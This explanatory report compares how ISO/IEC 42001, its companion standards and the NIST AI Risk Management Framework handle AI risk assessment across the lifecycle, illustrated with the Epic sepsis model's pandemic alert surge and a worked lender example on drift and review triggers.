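# Lifecycle risk management requirements in AI risk standards and frameworks

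## What lifecycle risk management means

Lifecycle risk management means assessing and controlling an AI system's risks from conception through design, testing, deployment and operation to retirement. Its core is the risk assessment, in which an organisation identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe it would be, and compares the result with set criteria. Standards bodies, regulators and lawmakers increasingly expect organisations to repeat the assessment after launch, because the conditions behind the first one change.

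The Epic Sepsis Model, used at many US hospitals, shows how this happens. It scans patient records and alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts between November 2019 and April 2020. In each of the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case, the model flagged 9% or 10% of patients per day. A hospital that checked the burden on its nurses in those weeks could reasonably have approved the model. Three weeks after the first case, it was flagging 21%. Daily alerts had risen from 953 to 1,363 even though the number of patients had fallen from 10,159 to 6,634, which at the old rate would have reduced alerts to about 620.

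The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses complained that there were too many. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and part of the rise in alerts occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker. But even correct alerts take up attention, and many hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections, not for a new virus. Much of the new risk lay with the people using the model, which shows why an assessment has to cover the whole system, meaning the trained model plus the software, data and people that put it to use.

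### The stages of the lifecycle

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) divide the AI lifecycle into eight stages in their joint AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022). ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) describes the work in each stage. India adopted that standard unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes* (2024). At each stage, a risk assessment can draw on something that did not exist at earlier stages.

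At inception, the organisation defines the problem and decides whether to use AI at all. There is nothing to test yet, so the organisation assesses the purpose: who could suffer from errors, how many errors are tolerable, and whether privacy law allows it to reuse personal data collected for something else. Stopping also costs the least at this stage. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) advises institutions that buy AI to evaluate the risks before they commit any budget.

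Design and development introduces the data, along with risks that nobody could have identified from the plan. ISO/IEC 5338 includes the well-known example of a model that was trained to recognise wolves in photographs but learned to detect snow, because all the wolf pictures were taken in winter. Similarly, developers can delete gender or ethnicity from a dataset and still find that other fields act as stand-ins. At this stage, the assessment can examine where the data came from, whom they leave out and whether an attacker could have tampered with them.

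The next stage, verification and validation, produces the first measured error rates, which can replace guesses about likelihood. Verification checks the system against its specified requirements, while validation checks whether it does its job in its intended setting. The error rates are only as reliable as the test that produced them. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), researchers found signs that the sepsis model was picking up on tests and treatments that doctors had already ordered. Evaluating the model on data from after those orders makes it look strong, but an alert at that point is of little use because the doctor already suspects sepsis.

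Deployment then ties the system to a particular site. Developers sometimes have to convert a model into another format to run it there, so the version in use may differ from the one they trained. Performance also varies between sites, so an average test result is a poor guide to how well a model will work at one hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that researchers examined more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals to find out why the sepsis model worked better in some places than in others.

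Once the system is in operation, monitoring shows how people use it and what inputs they give it. The Michigan nurses' complaints were information of this kind, which no laboratory test could have supplied because the burden of an alert depends on how many staff and patients are on the ward that day. Organisations that follow ISO/IEC 5338 should report and assess all incidents, including system failures and data errors.

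Continuous validation means repeatedly testing the live system with test data updated to reflect current conditions. The example lifecycle in ISO/IEC 22989 includes this stage only for systems with continuous learning, which keep training while in use, and the EDPS does the same. ISO/IEC 5338 includes it without that condition. A model that never changes can still lose accuracy when its operating environment changes, and regular tests also catch technical faults. Repeated results also give the assessment a trend, which shows whether last year's error rate still holds.

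In re-evaluation, the organisation compares its earlier risk assessment with the system's operating record to see whether its measures worked and which risks it missed. It adds newly found risks to the next round of assessment, and may return the system to development or even to inception.

Retiring an AI system has its own risks, many of which depend on who relies on the system. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter from a course on secure AI systems, gives the example of a retired fraud detector that keeps sending people false alarms because someone left an interface running. A trained model can also retain personal information in its parameters, so deleting the training data may not remove it.

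ISO/IEC 5338 does not prescribe a single lifecycle. Stages can repeat, overlap or run backwards, and different companies can own different stages. When they do, no single company sees everything an assessor could learn. An organisation that claims conformity must carry out the standard's processes, and justify and document any it omits as irrelevant. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI system lifecycle* uses a simpler model with three stages: discover, operate and retire.

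### Drift

Drift is a change in incoming data, or in the relation between the data and the correct answers, that alters a system's performance even though nobody changed the system.

In data drift, the inputs change. For example, a lender's model might judge 95% of salaried applicants correctly but only 70% of self-employed ones. If one applicant in ten is self-employed at launch, overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 70% = 92.5%. If four in ten are self-employed two years later, accuracy falls to 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%. The model's accuracy within each group hasn't changed, but the lender now makes 150 errors per 1,000 applications instead of 75.

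Concept drift occurs when the correct output for the same input changes. Suppose a model has learned to value land at €100 per square metre. It values a 1,000-square-metre plot at €100,000, which is correct until the market price rises to €130 per square metre. The plot now sells for €130,000, so the model undervalues it by €30,000.

The two forms require different checks. The lender can detect data drift by comparing this month's applicants with the training data, without knowing who will repay. The same comparison would miss the land model's error, because the plots look the same as before. Detecting that error usually takes recent sale prices, and in many applications the correct answers arrive late or never. ISO/IEC 5338 therefore includes a fallback of watching for unusual changes in the outputs. The alert counts in the sepsis study were this weaker kind of evidence, showing that something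 had changed but not whether the model had become less accurate.

### The risk management loop

The assessment at each stage follows a loop that comes from ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management whose current edition dates from 2018. The EDPS sets out the steps:

1. Identify: list the sources of risk, the events that might follow and the areas they would affect.
2. Analyse: estimate how likely each event is and how serious its consequences would be.
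3. Evaluate: compare the result with the organisation's criteria and decide whether the risk is acceptable.
4. Treat: avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk, then check whether the measures worked.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment. If it is still too high, the organisation adds further measures or abandons the system. Monitoring then provides new information, and the process repeats.

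The usual formula for the second step is risk = likelihood × impact. Since measurements are often hard to get, many organisations grade both in words and look up the risk in a matrix. In the EDPS guidance's matrix, which has four grades for each, a very likely event of very limited severity is a medium risk, and an unlikely event of very significant severity is a very high risk. If the grades were numbered 1 to 4, multiplying them would give 4 in both cases. The matrix therefore gives extra weight to severity, a value judgement that the formula does not show.

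For the sepsis model, the loop might start when a hospital identifies alert fatigue as a risk and decides that its nurses can handle alerts for at most 12% of patients per day. (This limit is invented, but the alert rates below are from Wong and colleagues.) Before the pandemic, the rate is 9% or 10%, and the hospital accepts the risk. In the week that begins 14 days after the first COVID-19 case, the rate reaches 15%, and the hospital has to act. It could raise the model's alert threshold, but the model would then miss more cases of sepsis, and the hospital would need to analyse that risk too.

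### Risk to the organisation and harm to people

Whose risk the loop addresses depends on how risk is defined. In the ISO 31000 tradition, risk means deviation from an organisation's objectives, whether positive or negative. The product-safety tradition defines risk in terms of harm. In ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, risk is the probability of harm combined with its severity, and harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts ISO 31000 to AI, acknowledges in a note that the two meanings often cause confusion. The note also appears in the European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024).

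The choice can reverse the outcome of an assessment. If the lender's model wrongly rejects 200 creditworthy people a year, the lender loses the interest on 200 loans and risks a lawsuit. It may sincerely judge this tolerable, but the rejected applicants bear most of the damage and had no part in setting the criteria.

An organisation can still use the ISO 31000 loop to protect people, as long as its objectives include their interests. The EDPS does this by assuming that an EU institution's objective is to process personal data without impeding anyone's fundamental rights. ISO/IEC 5338 allows for both traditions, referring organisations to ISO/IEC 23894 for AI risks in general and developers of medical devices to standards such as ISO 14971. The EU AI Act defines risk in terms of harm.

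### What starts a new review

A review trigger is anything that obliges an organisation to repeat or update an assessment. Calendar triggers are dates or intervals, such as once a year, and event triggers are occurrences such as an incident or a change of model. ISO/IEC 5338 uses both. Project reviews take place "periodically and at major events", and the factors that influence when to update a model include changes in working processes, drift, loss of precision and the time since the last update. The standard sets no interval, so each project has to decide how often to validate.

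Both kinds of trigger have gaps. A hospital that reviewed its sepsis model every January would have missed the surge between its 2020 and 2021 reviews. An event trigger would have worked better, but only because nurses noticed the problem and reported it. The lender's accuracy might decline from 92.5% to 85% without any noticeable event. A threshold can turn such a slow change into an event. If the lender must review the model once accuracy falls below 90%, the duty arises when the self-employed share passes 20%. However, this works only if someone measures accuracy on a regular schedule.

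### "Shall", "should" and legal force

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. An organisation that claims conformity must meet the requirements but can depart from the recommendations. Under ISO/IEC 5338, a project "shall" monitor for data drift and concept drift. An organisation "shall" keep an audit trail if its system is related to safety, but for other systems this is only a recommendation. ISO/IEC 23894 is guidance and uses "should"; the requirements that an organisation can be certified against are in ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

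Neither word creates a legal duty on its own, because nobody has to adopt the standard. National adoption does not change this, because it binds standards bodies, not companies. When the European standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 23894, their members in 34 countries had to make it a national standard by August 2024 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Companies that follow a standard must still follow the law. BSI's *Information technology* (2022), the British edition of the AI vocabulary, carries a notice that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations.

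A voluntary standard can acquire legal effect through a contract or legislation. If a customer writes it into a contract, ignoring it is a breach. In the EU, a harmonised standard is one that the Official Journal cites under a particular law, and a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. A company that doesn't follow it has to show compliance by other means. Regulators' guidance can add weight to a standard even before it is cited. The *Risk management guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, names ISO/IEC 23894 and a draft European standard, prEN 18228, as the future basis for managing risk across the lifecycle in line with the EU AI Act.

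## ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standards

ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation controls the AI it develops, supplies or uses. Two companion standards offer guidance on parts of that work, ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) on risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) on impact assessment. Of the three, only ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements for certification.

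ISO sells most of its standards, but India adopted ISO/IEC 42001 word for word, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) contains the main clauses and controls in full. The standard applies to organisations of any size in any sector, from a hospital with a sepsis model to a shop with a chatbot, so it sets no error rates or review dates. Organisations choose these themselves and must show that they keep to them.

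### Repeatable assessments

Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Clause 6.1.2 requires a process for identifying, analysing and evaluating risks. The standard defines risk in the ISO 31000 tradition, but the analysis must cover consequences for individuals and societies as well as the organisation. The lender in the earlier example would have to assess the consequences for applicants it wrongly rejects, but it would still decide how many wrong rejections are acceptable.

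Clause 6.1.2 also requires a process in which repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Suppose the lender has experts re-examine a sample of applications at launch and finds 75 wrong decisions per 1,000. Two years later, it saves money by counting only loans that went into default, and finds 40 per 1,000. The drop of almost half may not reflect lower risk, because the new count leaves out applicants the model wrongly rejected. To learn whether the risk has changed, the lender would have to repeat the original method or apply the new one to the launch data as well.

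The separate AI system impact assessment in clause 6.1.4 examines what a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could do to individuals, groups and societies in the technical and social setting where it runs. The organisation must document the result and consider it in the risk assessment. For the sepsis model, the impact assessment might find that nurses who receive too many alerts could overlook a patient in danger. The risk assessment would then estimate how likely this is and compare that likelihood with the hospital's limit.

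After choosing its measures, the organisation needs designated managers to approve the treatment plan and the residual risk. Under Clause 8.3, if a measure does not work, the organisation must review it and update the plan. For example, a hospital that raised its alert threshold and still had too many alerts would have to review that measure and update its plan, even if the model and the patients had not changed.

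### When a new assessment is due

The main timing rule is in clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which requires an organisation to perform risk assessments "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". The first "or" leaves it unclear how the calendar trigger and the event trigger relate.

A lender might schedule an assessment every January and replace its model in March. If the "or" in the clause offers a choice, the lender complies by keeping to its schedule, and the new model can run for ten months before the next assessment. The lender could also choose to assess only significant changes, which could leave an unchanged system unassessed for years unless the lender treated drift as a significant change. If the clause instead requires an assessment on both occasions, the lender must assess the replacement as soon as someone proposes it.

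Reading the clause as two separate duties fits its purpose better, since each trigger covers gaps in the other, but the wording does not rule out the weaker reading. Control A.2.4 requires a review of the AI policy "at planned intervals or additionally as needed", where "additionally" makes it clearer that unscheduled reviews are in addition to scheduled ones. An organisation can avoid this ambiguity by writing both triggers into its own procedures. Its internal auditors must then check whether it follows them, because clause 9.2 covers the organisation's own requirements as well as those in the standard.

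Clause 8.2 also sets no maximum interval between assessments, so one every five years would count as "planned", just as one every year would. The standard defines 26 terms, but "significant" is not one of them, so each organisation decides which changes count.

One workable rule would be to call a change significant if it could push a risk past the organisation's own criteria. Suppose the lender requires at least 90% accuracy, and its marketing team proposes a campaign that would raise the share of self-employed applicants from 10% to 25%. With the error rates from the earlier example, accuracy would fall to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 70% = 88.75%. The campaign would be a significant change even though the model stays the same, while a new colour scheme for the loan officers' screen would not be. The drawback is that the lender would have to assess every change roughly to find out which ones need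 a full assessment.

Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments at planned intervals or "when significant changes are proposed to occur". Read literally, this leaves out changes that nobody proposed, such as the pandemic for the hospitals with the sepsis model. Clause 8.2 also covers changes that occur without being proposed, so the pandemic could trigger a new risk assessment while the impact assessment waited for its next planned date. The hospital would then be estimating its new risk with a pre-pandemic account of the consequences. It is unclear whether the drafters intended this difference, but a careful organisation would reassess impacts after unproposed changes too.

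Clause 8.1 narrows these gaps. The organisation must control planned changes, review the consequences of unintended ones and mitigate any harmful effects as necessary. So even if the "or" in clause 8.2 offers a choice, every change should get some review, although it can be much lighter than a full assessment. Clause 8.1 mainly concerns the organisation's processes, and how far it extends to a model's behaviour is open to interpretation. It also requires control over relevant products and services from outside suppliers. A hospital that rents its model will usually need a contract that requires the vendor to announce updates, because the hospital cannot assess a change it does not know about.

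### Monitoring, management review and correction

Clause 9 requires monitoring but lets the organisation decide what to measure, how and when. It also requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals, but sets no maximum interval.

The management review under clause 9.3 covers the management system as a whole, not each AI system. Top managers consider changes in the organisation's circumstances and in the needs of interested parties, as well as trends in monitoring results, audit results and failures to meet requirements. The clause does not list risk assessment results as an input. A company with twenty AI systems could meet the clause in one meeting by looking at trends across all of them, which might not reveal a serious problem in one system.

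Clause 10.2 applies when the organisation discovers a nonconformity, which is a failure to meet a requirement. The organisation must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases, and later check whether the correction worked. The clause is triggered by an event, but harm to people does not trigger it automatically. If a hospital never set a limit on alerts, an excessive number of them might not breach any stated requirement. The definition also includes requirements that are "generally implied", so the excess might still count as a nonconformity, but that would be a matter of judgement.

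### Controls across the lifecycle

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls, which are measures for managing risk. Nine of them, in group A.6, cover the AI system lifecycle. Annex B gives guidance on how to apply each control.

| Control | What the organisation documents or does | Related guidance in Annex B |
|---|---|---|
| A.6.1.2 | Objectives for responsible development | Build the objectives into each stage, from requirements to validation |
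| A.6.1.3 | The design and development process | Decide at which stages to assess impacts and who must sign off |
| A.6.2.2 | Requirements for new systems and material enhancements | Revisit them if the system cannot work as intended or new information arises |
| A.6.2.3 | Design and development choices | Keep records through repeated rounds of design |
| A.6.2.4 | Verification and validation measures | Set acceptable error rates and evaluation criteria |
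| A.6.2.5 | A deployment plan | Meet the release criteria before release |
| A.6.2.6 | Monitoring, repairs, updates and support | Watch for failures, drift and unexpected uses |
| A.6.2.7 | Technical documents for users, partners and authorities | Record updates and evaluate the type of change |
| A.6.2.8 | Event logs, at least while the system is in use | Record operation outside the intended conditions |

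None of the nine controls is about decommissioning. Control A.4.6, on the staff and skills an organisation needs at different stages, mentions it, but no control covers switching a system off safely or dealing with personal information that a model may retain. ISO/IEC 5338, the lifecycle standard, covers decommissioning.

The guidance in B.5.2 comes closest to explaining what a significant change is. It recommends that organisations define the circumstances in which they will perform an impact assessment, and suggests three groups:

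- the intended purpose and context of use, including how critical they are, and significant changes to them
- the complexity of the technology and the level of automation, and significant changes to these
- the sensitivity of the data types and sources, and significant changes to this.

Suppose the lender's model only advises loan officers, and the lender now wants it to reject applications without human involvement. The model, data and purpose could stay the same, but the level of automation would rise, and more errors would go uncaught. The list helps an organisation notice changes like this. However, it still contains the word "significant", and it only gives circumstances that the procedures "can" include.

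B.6.2.6 covers systems in operation. An organisation should monitor a system that keeps learning from live data to make sure it still meets its design goals. Other systems can lose performance through drift, and monitoring can show when they need retraining. Organisations should also have a process for updates that covers the affected components, the schedule and what to tell users. If people use a system for a purpose its designers did not plan, the organisation should consider whether that use is appropriate.

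The choice of metric determines which changes the monitoring can detect. As an example, the guidance suggests that an organisation could set a minimum F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases in a single number:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct alerts, FP the number of false alerts and FN the number of missed cases. Suppose a hospital has 100 sepsis cases, and its model catches 80, misses 20 and raises 20 false alerts. Its F1 score is 160 / 200 = 0.80. A year later, the model catches 72 of 100 cases, misses 28 and raises 8 false alerts, and its F1 score is still 144 / 180 = 0.80. The model now misses eight more patients, but a review trigger based on F1 would not be activated. The guidance addresses this in general terms by advising organisations to identify all relevant metrics and how they depend on each other.

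When an organisation retrains a model, B.6.2.7 recommends an internal evaluation of the type of change. The organisation then has to decide whether the change is significant enough to require a new risk assessment under clause 8.2. If it retrains a model every week, it needs a rule for this decision, because a full assessment each time would be impractical.

### The statement of applicability

Organisations do not have to use every control in Annex A, and they can add their own. Under clause 6.1.3, an organisation determines which controls it needs to treat its risks, then compares them with the annex to check that it has not overlooked any. It then writes a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding them.

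Some exclusions are straightforward. For example, a shop that buys a finished chatbot has little use for controls on design and development. The standard also allows an organisation to leave out a control, either in general or for a particular system, if its own risk assessment finds the control unnecessary.

The reasoning for excluding a control can become circular. Suppose a lender judges at launch that its credit model is unlikely to drift, and so excludes control A.6.2.6. Without regular monitoring, it will have little evidence against that judgement, and the next assessment may repeat it. An auditor can challenge the reasoning, but the standard does not specify how much evidence an exclusion needs.

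The statement covers controls, not the requirements in the main clauses. If the lender excluded all four controls on impact assessment in group A.5, it would still have to assess impacts under clauses 6.1.4 and 8.4. It would lose the explicit instruction to do so throughout the system's lifecycle, which appears in the A.5 controls but not in those clauses. The guidance in Annex B is labelled "normative", which usually indicates requirements, but an organisation can depart from it when implementing a control without recording a justification.

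### Reassessment under ISO/IEC 42005

ISO/IEC 42005 covers much of what ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open about impact assessments. It was published in May 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It is guidance, so organisations cannot fail an audit merely by departing from it.

Clause 5.4 deals with timing. In the final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), it recommends that organisations decide in advance when to perform an assessment, how thorough to make it, and when they can reuse or revise an old one. It then lists changes after which an organisation "should consider reassessment":

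- the intended use or the users
- customer expectations
- the system itself, including its data, complexity, type or performance
- the operational environment
- the surrounding context, including laws, contracts, internal policies, interested parties, and the places and sectors in which the organisation works or expects to work.

This list is broader than the one in Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001, and it doesn't limit the triggers to significant changes. Reassessment can be prompted by a fall in performance, including from drift, or by a new law, even if the system works exactly as before. But the draft only says that organisations "should consider" reassessment, so an organisation could look at a change, decide against reassessment and still have followed the recommendation. The law firm CMS's *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary for company lawyers, describes reassessment after such changes as "required",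 which is stronger than the wording of the final draft.

The draft also recommends completing both the risk assessment and the impact assessment before implementing the change that triggered them. This works for changes the organisation controls, such as the lender's decision to let its model reject applicants automatically. The organisation can't delay drift, a pandemic or a shift in customer expectations, so it can only prepare for these in advance or assess them afterwards.

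Organisations can limit the work by reserving full assessments for high-risk systems. They should document what counts as high risk and can use a shorter assessment to decide which systems qualify. This classification can go out of date, just as a full assessment can. A lender might reasonably skip the full assessment for a model that chooses which customers receive a brochure, but that decision no longer holds if the lender later uses the same scores to set credit limits. The lender would miss this if it applied the reassessment triggers only to systems with a full assessment.

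When only one component changes, the organisation can limit the assessment to that component. The draft warns, however, that such a change can affect the impact of the whole system. For example, staff might check a model's answers less often if it replaces a less accurate one, and an assessment of the model alone would not detect that. The published edition also has a clause on monitoring and review, which CMS summarises as a duty to monitor continuously and review periodically so that assessments stay current.

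### ISO/IEC 23894 and the four-trigger claim

ISO/IEC 23894 follows the structure of ISO 31000 clause by clause, and in many places states only that the general guidance applies. Its additions often concern change. The European edition from CEN-CENELEC describes dynamic risk management as particularly important for AI because systems can adapt during use, customers' expectations can shift quickly and legal requirements change often.

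The recommendations that follow are mostly about gathering information. Developers should keep track of how others use their systems, and users can keep records of use throughout a system's lifetime. Where contracts or intellectual property limit what a developer can track, the organisation should record these limits in its risk management process and update them when business conditions change. The standard also recommends an inventory of where the organisation develops or uses AI. Without one, a well-designed review trigger can still fail, because nobody is responsible for a system that managers have forgotten or never knew about.

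Annex C links the risk management process to the lifecycle stages in ISO/IEC 22989. It is informative, meaning it contains no requirements, and the introduction calls it "an example mapping". Organisations can use it to plan what to do at each stage, but it doesn't oblige them to repeat an assessment at any stage.

Some compliance guides attribute much firmer rules to ISO/IEC 23894. Standard Intelligence, which publishes guidance on complying with the EU AI Act, says the standard defines specific review triggers, including a change in intended purpose, a change in operational domain, a new data source and a new model version.

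The freely available part of the standard does not contain these triggers. It covers the principles, the framework and the beginning of the process clause, and its section on adapting the framework only refers to ISO 31000. The triggers could still appear in clause 6.6, on monitoring and review, or in Annex C, neither of which is in the free preview. The contents list in ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023) shows that clause 6.6 begins on the same page as the clauses before and after it, which leaves room for a short list but not for detailed rules. Even if the four triggers do appear, they would be recommendations or examples, since the standard is guidance.

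Similar triggers do appear in the other two standards, although the match is imperfect:

| Trigger in the guide | ISO/IEC 42001, guidance in B.5.2 | ISO/IEC 42005, final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Changed intended purpose | Significant change to the intended purpose | Change in intended use, including users |
| Changed operational domain | Significant change to the context of use | Change in operational environment, location or sector |
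| New data source | Significant change to the sensitivity of data types and sources | Change in the data used |
| New model version | Significant change to complexity or level of automation | Change in the system itself, including its complexity, type or performance |

If the lender starts buying income data from a second supplier, and the new data are no more sensitive than the old, B.5.2 arguably does not call for an impact assessment, but the draft of ISO/IEC 42005 suggests considering one. A new model version of the same complexity is a similar case. An organisation that wants the four triggers as fixed rules should write them into its own procedures, because an auditor or regulator may not find them in ISO/IEC 23894.

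### What a certificate verifies

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 means that a certification body has audited an organisation's AI management system and found that it meets the standard. The auditors look for evidence that the organisation has set risk criteria, performed assessments when its plan required them, kept the results and corrected failures. They work from samples, so they don't examine every assessment.

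An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not show that a particular AI system is accurate, fair or safe. Suppose one lender sets its minimum accuracy at 90% and a competitor sets it at 80%. If accuracy falls to 85% at both, only the first lender has breached its criterion. The competitor could continue using its system and keep its certificate if it had followed its own process and could justify the 80% limit.

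An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might not cover the whole organisation. Clause 4.3 lets the organisation set the boundaries of its management system, which can include only some of its departments or products. A hospital that buys a model from a certified vendor should check that the certificate covers the model, and ask for the statement of applicability to see which controls the vendor left out. The hospital may not receive the vendor's impact assessment, because the standard allows organisations to share the results with interested parties "where appropriate" but does not require them to publish anything.

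Certification adds an external audit schedule. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, certificates run in three-year cycles with surveillance audits at least once a calendar year. ISO/IEC 42006 (2025) adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Yearly audits make it harder for an organisation to abandon its process after the first audit. However, they check the management system, so they don't force the organisation to reassess each AI system every year. An auditor may accept a three-year interval between reassessments if the organisation has planned it and can defend it.

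The number of certificates would be a poor measure of how well lifecycle risk management works, because it would show how many organisations had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 but not whether their auditors had questioned long intervals, weak criteria or convenient exclusions. To judge that, researchers would need to compare audit reports with what the systems later did, and the standard does not oblige organisations to publish either. European standards bodies have been preparing separate standards for compliance with the EU AI Act, including EN 18286 on quality management and the draft prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

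## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it suits organisations of any size in any sector, but it is voluntary and contains no requirements. It describes 72 outcomes, such as having a plan for monitoring, and organisations choose which to pursue. Version 1.0 is still current, but NIST is revising it, according to the agency's official *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

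A companion Playbook suggests actions for each outcome. NIST describes it as "neither a checklist nor set of steps", and organisations can use as many or as few of the suggestions as they like.

### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the outcomes into four functions:

- Govern: set policies, responsibilities and risk tolerance, meaning how much risk the organisation is prepared to bear.
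- Map: establish what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test and monitor those risks.
- Manage: decide what to do about them, and do it.

Govern applies throughout the lifecycle, and an organisation can return to Map, Measure and Manage at any point, so the functions are not lifecycle stages. Suppose the lender from the earlier examples notes that its credit model could wrongly reject self-employed applicants (Map). It finds that the model judges only 70% of them correctly (Measure), so it sends their applications to a loan officer (Manage). At launch, self-employed people submit 100 of every 1,000 applications. Two years later, they submit 400, and the lender has to map the new situation before it can judge whether its loan officers can handle the extra applications.

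The people involved change from stage to stage. NIST's *Descriptions of AI Actor Tasks* lists them along with the testing that belongs to each stage:

| Stage | Main tasks | People involved include | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Set objectives and requirements, gather and clean data | Data scientists, domain experts, lawyers, members of affected communities | Check assumptions about the design, data and setting |
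| Development | Choose, train and calibrate models | Machine learning experts, developers | Validate the model |
| Deployment | Pilot the system, check legal compliance and fit with older systems | System integrators, end users, domain experts | Test the whole system in production and recalibrate it |
| Operation and monitoring | Run the system and regularly assess its output and impacts | Operators, auditors, compliance experts, managers | Track incidents, look for new risks, handle complaints |

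NIST's *Audience* (2023) recommends separating the people who build and use a model from those who verify and validate it. Senior managers and the board are responsible for governance at every stage. It assigns no group specifically to retirement, so each organisation has to decide who switches a system off.

### Outcomes that concern timing

Manage 1.1 covers deciding whether a system achieves its purposes and whether its development or deployment "should proceed". The organisation chooses who decides, what evidence they need and whether they revisit the decision after launch. NIST comes closest to setting a limit in *Framing Risk* (2023), which recommends stopping safely when risks are unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present. Below that level, organisations set their own risk tolerance, as they do under ISO/IEC 42001.

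Three outcomes concern measurement in operation. Under Measure 2.4, the organisation monitors how the system functions and behaves in production. Under Measure 2.6, it evaluates safety risks "regularly", at an interval it chooses, and shows before deploying a system that the residual risk is within the organisation's risk tolerance. Measure 3.1 is broader because it includes unanticipated risks. A hospital could satisfy Measure 2.4 by counting the sepsis cases its model misses, but Measure 3.1 also requires a way to find problems the hospital did not think to count, such as nurses starting to ignore alerts.

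The metrics can also become inadequate, so Measure 1.2 calls for regular checks on whether they are still appropriate. A check could reveal that the F1 score in the earlier hospital example did not reflect a rise in missed cases.

Govern 1.5 covers planned monitoring and periodic review, "including determining the frequency of periodic review". The organisation has to choose an interval, but Govern 1.5 does not limit its length. NIST matches it to clauses 8.2 to 8.4 of ISO/IEC 42001, although those clauses also cover significant changes and Govern 1.5 only calls for review at scheduled intervals.

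Manage 4.1 covers changes to a system. It calls for post-deployment monitoring plans that include user feedback, ways to appeal or override decisions, incident response and change management, but does not define which changes count or when one requires a new assessment. In the Playbook, NIST's *Govern* suggests policies for regular impact assessments at key stages, connected to how often the system is updated. NIST's *Manage* suggests tracking changes to datasets, such as deletion requests, and holding red-teaming exercises, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail, at "a prescribed cadence", but does not specify the cadence. A lender would still have to decide whether to run a new test after deleting 50 customers' records or only after deleting 5,000.

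Some changes come from outside the organisation. Manage 3.2 calls for monitoring pre-trained models, which organisations often obtain from other companies and adapt. If a supplier updates the model behind a lender's chatbot, the update might not appear in the lender's change log, so the lender also needs to test the chatbot's answers.

Manage 2.4 covers replacing, disengaging or deactivating systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Organisations should assign responsibility for this in advance, but they set their own thresholds. The Playbook suggests considering deactivation when risks exceed the organisation's tolerance, when it can't fix a problem in time, or when the system reaches the end of its life. It also recommends setting criteria for putting a repaired system back into use. The wording of Manage 2.4 doesn't cover systems that do harm while working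 as intended. The sepsis model, for example, was meant to produce alerts, and the nurses complained that it produced too many. The Playbook's broader reference to risk tolerance covers that case better.

Govern 1.7 calls for procedures to retire systems safely, which none of the lifecycle controls in ISO/IEC 42001 covers. The organisation decides what to keep and for how long. The Playbook warns against indiscriminate deletion because regulators or investigators may later need the model. But a trained model can retain personal information, so keeping it creates a privacy risk. A lender might store a retired model with restricted access for as long as customers can challenge its decisions, then delete it.

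### A strong policy and a weak one

A hospital could turn Govern 1.5 into this policy for its sepsis model:

1. Every morning, the nursing office calculates the average share of patients flagged per day over the past seven days. If it exceeds 12%, the hospital reviews the model within one week.
2. Every three months, an analyst who did not set up the model compares its alerts with confirmed sepsis cases and reports how many it missed.
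3. The hospital repeats the full risk assessment every January, and before it changes the model, the alert threshold or the wards that use it.
4. If a review is late, the medical director decides in writing whether the alerts stay on.
5. Every January, the quality committee checks whether the reviews took place on time and whether they missed problems that staff had reported.

The much weaker policy below also fits the wording of Govern 1.5:

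> The IT department continually monitors AI systems. The IT director reviews the risk management process and its results every five years.

It plans both monitoring and review, assigns responsibilities and sets a frequency. In the earlier sepsis study, alert rates had passed 12% by the end of the third week after the first COVID-19 case. In spring 2020, the strong policy would have required a hospital with those rates to hold a review within four weeks of that case. Under the weak policy, a hospital that had completed its last review in January 2020 would not have had to hold another until January 2025.

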